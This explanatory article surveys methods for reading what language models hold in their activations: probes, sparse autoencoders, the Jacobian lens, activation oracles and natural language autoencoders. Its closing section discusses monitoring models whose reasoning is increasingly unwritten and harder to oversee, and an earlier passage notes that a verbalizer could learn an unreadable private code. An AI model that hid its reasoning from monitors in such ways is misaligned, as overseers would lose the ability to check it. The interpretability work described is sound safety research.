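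A weight component, like either part of the Curie matrix, could in principle store a single fact even if it is spread across every number in the matrix. To show this in a real model, researchers would have to remove the component and find that the model no longer gave Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace, whatever the wording or language of the question, but still gave her profession and Pierre's birthplace correctly. The model should also need about as much training to relearn her birthplace as to learn a new fact of the same kind, because quick relearning would suggest that the fact was still there.

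Even a component that passed these tests might store only a one-way association rather than a belief. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. A model may therefore use different weights to get from Marie Curie to Warsaw than to get from Warsaw to Marie Curie. If a researcher removed only the weights used in the first direction, the model might still name her when asked which famous physicist was born in Warsaw.

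## How much of what a network holds can be read out

A model that can't name the physicist born in Warsaw may still contain the information, so its answers alone can underestimate what it holds. Researchers try to recover the rest by reading the model's activations. They might report how many facts they recovered, how much of an activation they could reconstruct, or how much the output changed when they altered the part they could read. These measures can give very different impressions of the same model.

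### Facts that models fail to state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared what three models could state with what a probe could recover from their activations. To use the same definition of knowledge for both, they paired every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and calculated

knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

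An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating an answer, or the probability of "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe that read the activations after the model had processed a question together with a candidate answer.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. Two answers were right ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, its "True" judgments in five, and the probe in all eight.

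The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers per question. The probe beat the best external score for every model and every type of question, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama 3 8B. The best external score was always the "True" judgment, so just asking a model to check an answer can recover some of what it fails to state.

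In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. This is more surprising the more different wrong answers there were. A random ranking would put the right answer first 9% of the time with ten wrong answers, but only 1% of the time with a hundred. The average gap of 40% is stronger evidence because it does not depend on a single answer coming first.

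The probe learned from other questions, so it could not have memorized these answers. But it only had to recognize a right answer that someone supplied, which is easier than recalling one. Using it to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. The study covered only one wording of each question and no model above 9 billion parameters, so the gap may be different in larger models.

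Iyer and colleagues found a similar gap for emotions, where probes recovered finer labels than the models gave when asked. A model's failure to use the word "melancholy" is therefore weak evidence that its activations lack the concept.

### What dictionaries leave unexplained

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct the whole activation. But the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance unexplained and had no features for many London boroughs the model could name.

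When researchers test a model's predictions with the SAE's reconstructions in place of its activations, they often report the result as

loss recovered = (loss with the activations deleted − loss with the SAE) / (loss with the activations deleted − normal loss)

Suppose a model's normal loss is 2.0, substituting the SAE's reconstruction for the activations raises it to 2.2, and deleting the activations raises it to 12. The loss recovered is 9.8/10, or 98%. But if lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes ten times as much computing power, the model with the SAE performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

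In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) then available at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda replied that this conversion is hard to do accurately and that SAEs might be useful anyway. The estimate is two years old and newer SAEs may do better, but the objection to the percentages still holds.

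In 2024, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of an SAE's error, so the error is not just noise. A researcher could test whether a dictionary has left out the difference between grief and melancholy by subtracting the SAE's reconstruction from each activation and training a probe on what remains. If the probe separated the two emotions on new passages, at least some of the distinction would lie outside the dictionary.

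### How the Jacobian lens works

Applying the unembedding after an earlier layer shows which tokens the model would favour if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of a network but gives mostly noise earlier, because the remaining layers still have a lot to change. The Jacobian lens corrects for the average effect of those layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026).

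A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual stream per unit of a small change in one number of the stream at layer ℓ. The lens averages these tables:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Including later positions lets the lens detect words the model might say further on, and averaging over prompts removes effects that depend on one particular context. The readout is then

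readout = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

where W is the unembedding, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation would, on average, dispose the model to say.

Suppose again that the unembedding uses the first number in the stream as the score for "mourning" and the second as the score for "wistful". An activation of (1, 3) in a middle layer would appear to favour "wistful". But if the remaining layers on average turn (a, b) into (2b, a), the activation becomes (6, 1), so the lens ranks "mourning" first.

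Each token also has a lens vector, the direction in the stream that most raises that token's score in the readout. In the example, the vector for "mourning" is (0, 2). Researchers can use these vectors to change an activation as well as read it.

### Swapping one concept for another

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" contains neither "spider" nor the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then measured how much the activation contained of the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. If the two vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (4, 1, 7) would become (1, 4, 7). After the swap, the model answered "6" instead of "8".

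On 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the model probably used the animal to work out the number of legs. The alternative is that the spider vector might contain some of the vector for "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly.

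To measure how much of a concept the lens captures, Gurnee and colleagues first obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the model's activation before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a readable part, which is a sum of up to 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. Then they told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they used either the readable part or the remainder, at the same strength, to swap its choice for another item in the category.

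| What the researchers swapped | Share of the concept vector's variance | Swaps that put the new item in the top five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors alone | Not applicable | 88% |
| Readable part of the concept vector | 6–7% (median) | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | About 93% | 5% |

When the researchers also stopped the remainder from changing the readable part in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

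This result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions that affect the model's output. Prompts that require reasoning about an intermediate step are a better test. On 90 such prompts, the readable part usually made up 10–15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder worked 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers held the readable part fixed. So the share of variance a method explains is a poor guide to how much of the model's reasoning it captures.

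### What the model does without the readable part

The other 93% may also affect what the model does. In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so something outside the readable part must have kept it in that language.

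A model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. When Claude continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke its lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer.

The lens might therefore miss melancholy in a model that is writing a melancholy passage well. Gurnee and colleagues found that the name of a passage's tone appeared at few or no positions in the lens when they asked Claude to predict the next word, but at several when they asked it to name the tone. A researcher who sees no "melancholy" in the lens should repeat the reading with a prompt that asks about the mood.

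The researchers also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except those for words Claude was about to say. Claude could still tell positive from negative text about as well as before, so it doesn't seem to need these readable vectors to detect broad sentiment. But it got much worse at multi-step reasoning and at writing sonnets. When asked to describe what someone feels while waiting by the phone for dreaded news, it produced something closer to a log of events. With grief and melancholy, it might likewise still be able to sort passages by emotion but no longer be able to describe what each emotion is like.

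### Words that take several tokens

The lens has one vector per token, so it can't name a concept whose word takes several tokens. For "blackmail" it showed only "black", and for "photosynthesis" only "phot". This is a serious problem for fine distinctions, because rarer words are more likely to be split. If a tokenizer kept "grief" whole but split "melancholy" after "mel", the lens could show "grief" but would show melancholy only as "mel", which might also begin "melody". A researcher might then conclude that the model represents every kind of sadness as grief, when the tokenizer caused the difference in what the lens showed.

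Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. Claude wrote passages for which a given word was the natural next word, without using the word in the passage. The researchers averaged the activations at the end of these passages and calculated

template = (covariance + λI)⁻¹ · (average before this word − average before all words)

The first factor reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot whatever the next word is, and λ keeps the calculation stable. With this lens, "photosynthesis" can be read as a whole word. The lens was also used to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, after which the model gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as German. But the template lens tends to show the final answer too early and miss the steps before it. It also needs its list of words in advance, so someone would have to add any less common term for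 sadness.

Even with a complete vocabulary, the lens returns a list of words without the relations between them. A list containing "widow", "sister" and "grief" doesn't show whether the widow or her sister is grieving, and it would look much the same if the text said that neither was.

In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, an improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey. The original average includes some token positions with very noisy rates of change. The new method sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. It also calculates the Jacobians differently and filters out spurious tokens. In Anthropic's tests, it showed the hidden steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. It is still a single map per layer that can replace the original,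 so it does not by itself solve the problem of words that span several tokens.

### Outside commentary on the lens

Much of the outside discussion has been about consciousness. In global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it to many specialized processes. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the readable part, which they call the "J-space", has a similar role in a language model. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities between the J-space and the human workspace. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work repeatedly with Lindsey in May and June 2026, and they note that the Anthropic report changed during that time, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore informed outside criticism, but it isn't an independent replication.

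Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A list of tokens can't express a thought such as "this woman is sad, but nobody has died", so several groups have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. In LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model receives an activation from another model and a question about it. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they know from the text that produced the activation, such as a system prompt that describes the user. Karvonen and colleagues, who later called such models activation oracles, found that they answered questions better after first learning to reconstruct text from activations.

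An oracle is appealing because a researcher can ask it directly whether a passage is about grief or melancholy. But the oracle is itself a language model, so if an activation contained only "burial" and "sad", it might infer grief even if the original model had not. Probes can also learn the task themselves, but the problem is worse with an oracle because it has already learned a lot about grief before it is trained as an oracle.

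*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) objects that oracles can learn only from cases where researchers already know what an activation contains. Researchers can easily create such cases by putting a fact in a system prompt, but doing so is much harder for a thought the model never expresses. An oracle trained on facts from prompts might therefore not work on unexpressed thoughts.

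### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the need for known answers by testing whether someone could recover the activation from its description. Their method, which they published in May 2026, uses two networks that both start as copies of the model under study. The **verbalizer** receives an activation h in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description z. The **reconstructor**, a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces

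error = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which a description earns a higher reward the smaller its reconstruction error. The researchers report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − error / (error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder reduced it to 0.15, the fraction of error removed would be 0.7. The study's autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

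This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. The verbalizer could get a high reward by using a code that only the reconstructor could decode. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this step alone, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. The researchers then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. According to Anthropic, the descriptions became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

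The researchers also tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced every reference to the rabbit in the description with one to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two results. The model then ended the couplet with a mouse or a house about half the time. This shows that descriptions can contain something that affects the output, but not that every sentence in them is true, because the edit changed the whole theme at once.

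Descriptions have also given researchers useful leads. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The team then found evidence for this in faulty training data, where someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

### Right about the theme, wrong about the details

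The descriptions often include false statements, which the researchers call confabulations. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the verbalizer might output the name of a king from that dynasty who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these false claims usually still fit the theme of the text. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

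This kind of error makes it especially hard to tell grief from melancholy, because both involve sadness and often differ in a detail, such as whether a particular person has died. A verbalizer could correctly describe the sadness in a melancholy passage but invent a dead husband, making the passage seem to be about grief. If it did this for sad passages in general, the same mistake would recur at neighbouring tokens, so checking whether a detail is repeated across tokens would not catch it.

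The training objective also barely penalizes the verbalizer for losing this distinction. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the average activations for grief and melancholy were 0.447 apart, and the other variation among passages had a total variance of about 46. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "sadness" for both emotions and the reconstructor returned the point halfway between them. This would add 0.224², or 0.05, to the squared error, which is about 0.1% of the variance. An autoencoder could therefore lose the distinction entirely and still explain 0.8 of the variance.

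Researchers could test the distinction between grief and melancholy directly by feeding activations from matched passages to the verbalizer and having readers sort its descriptions by emotion without seeing the passages. They could also replace only the words for grief in one description with words for melancholy, then run both versions through the reconstructor. If the two outputs differed in the same direction as activations from grief and melancholy passages do, at least the reconstructor would be linking the words to the right change in activations.

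### Objections to the autoencoders

Dubach (2026) accepts that the method works but argues that Anthropic's announcement omitted three structural problems. Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, raise their own objection, that the reconstructor can learn to use the verbalizer's false statements because the two train together. If the verbalizer tended to write "a widow" whenever a text was quiet and sad, the reconstructor could learn that "a widow" means quiet sadness, which would improve the reconstruction but mislead a human reader.

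The researchers suggest an alternative to natural language autoencoders called the oracle lens. It also writes phrases, but they train its reconstructor in advance and then hold it fixed. The reconstructor can only add up vectors for particular phrases, so a false phrase is less likely to acquire a private meaning. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle lens explained 31% of the variance, but the researchers had rescaled the activations first, so this number is not directly comparable with the autoencoders' 0.6 to 0.8. They think the oracle lens may capture only what the model could readily put into words, while the autoencoders try to describe everything in the activation. If so, the oracle lens should explain less.

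The verbalizer first learns to describe activations by training on Claude's summaries of the preceding text, and the style of those summaries persists through the rest of training. It may therefore describe what a text is probably about even where the model has represented something else. Researchers could test this on passages the model misinterprets, such as a joke obituary for a laptop that it treats as a real death, by checking whether the verbalizer describes a real death or a joke.

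Chalnev independently developed a very similar pair of networks at about the same time, which is somewhat reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also released their code and trained autoencoders for open models, so other groups can repeat these tests.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Once someone has calculated the Jacobian for a layer, each reading takes little more than one matrix multiplication, so a company could apply the lens to many conversations. A natural language autoencoder needs much more computation because it has to generate a paragraph for every activation.

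| Method | What the researcher gets | What it can miss or get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one chosen label | Anything nobody thought to label |
| SAE | A list of active dictionary entries | Rare concepts and the unexplained variance |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of tokens | Longer words, relations and automatic processing |
| Activation oracle | Answers to questions | Thoughts unlike its training examples |
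| Natural language autoencoder | A written description | Details, some of which it invents |

A probe trained on matched passages is still the most direct test for grief and melancholy, because the researcher can count its errors. The text-based methods are better for finding differences nobody thought to look for. A description might suggest that the model separates the two emotions by whether the person expects to feel better, and a researcher could then build a probe to test that.

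### Anthropic's change of priorities

Reading out everything a network holds has lost support as a research goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. Its interpretability team had long tried to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts work together. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

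Reading a network's activations is becoming more urgent, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who rely on written reasoning will therefore miss more of how a model reaches its answers.

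Lindsey thinks that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
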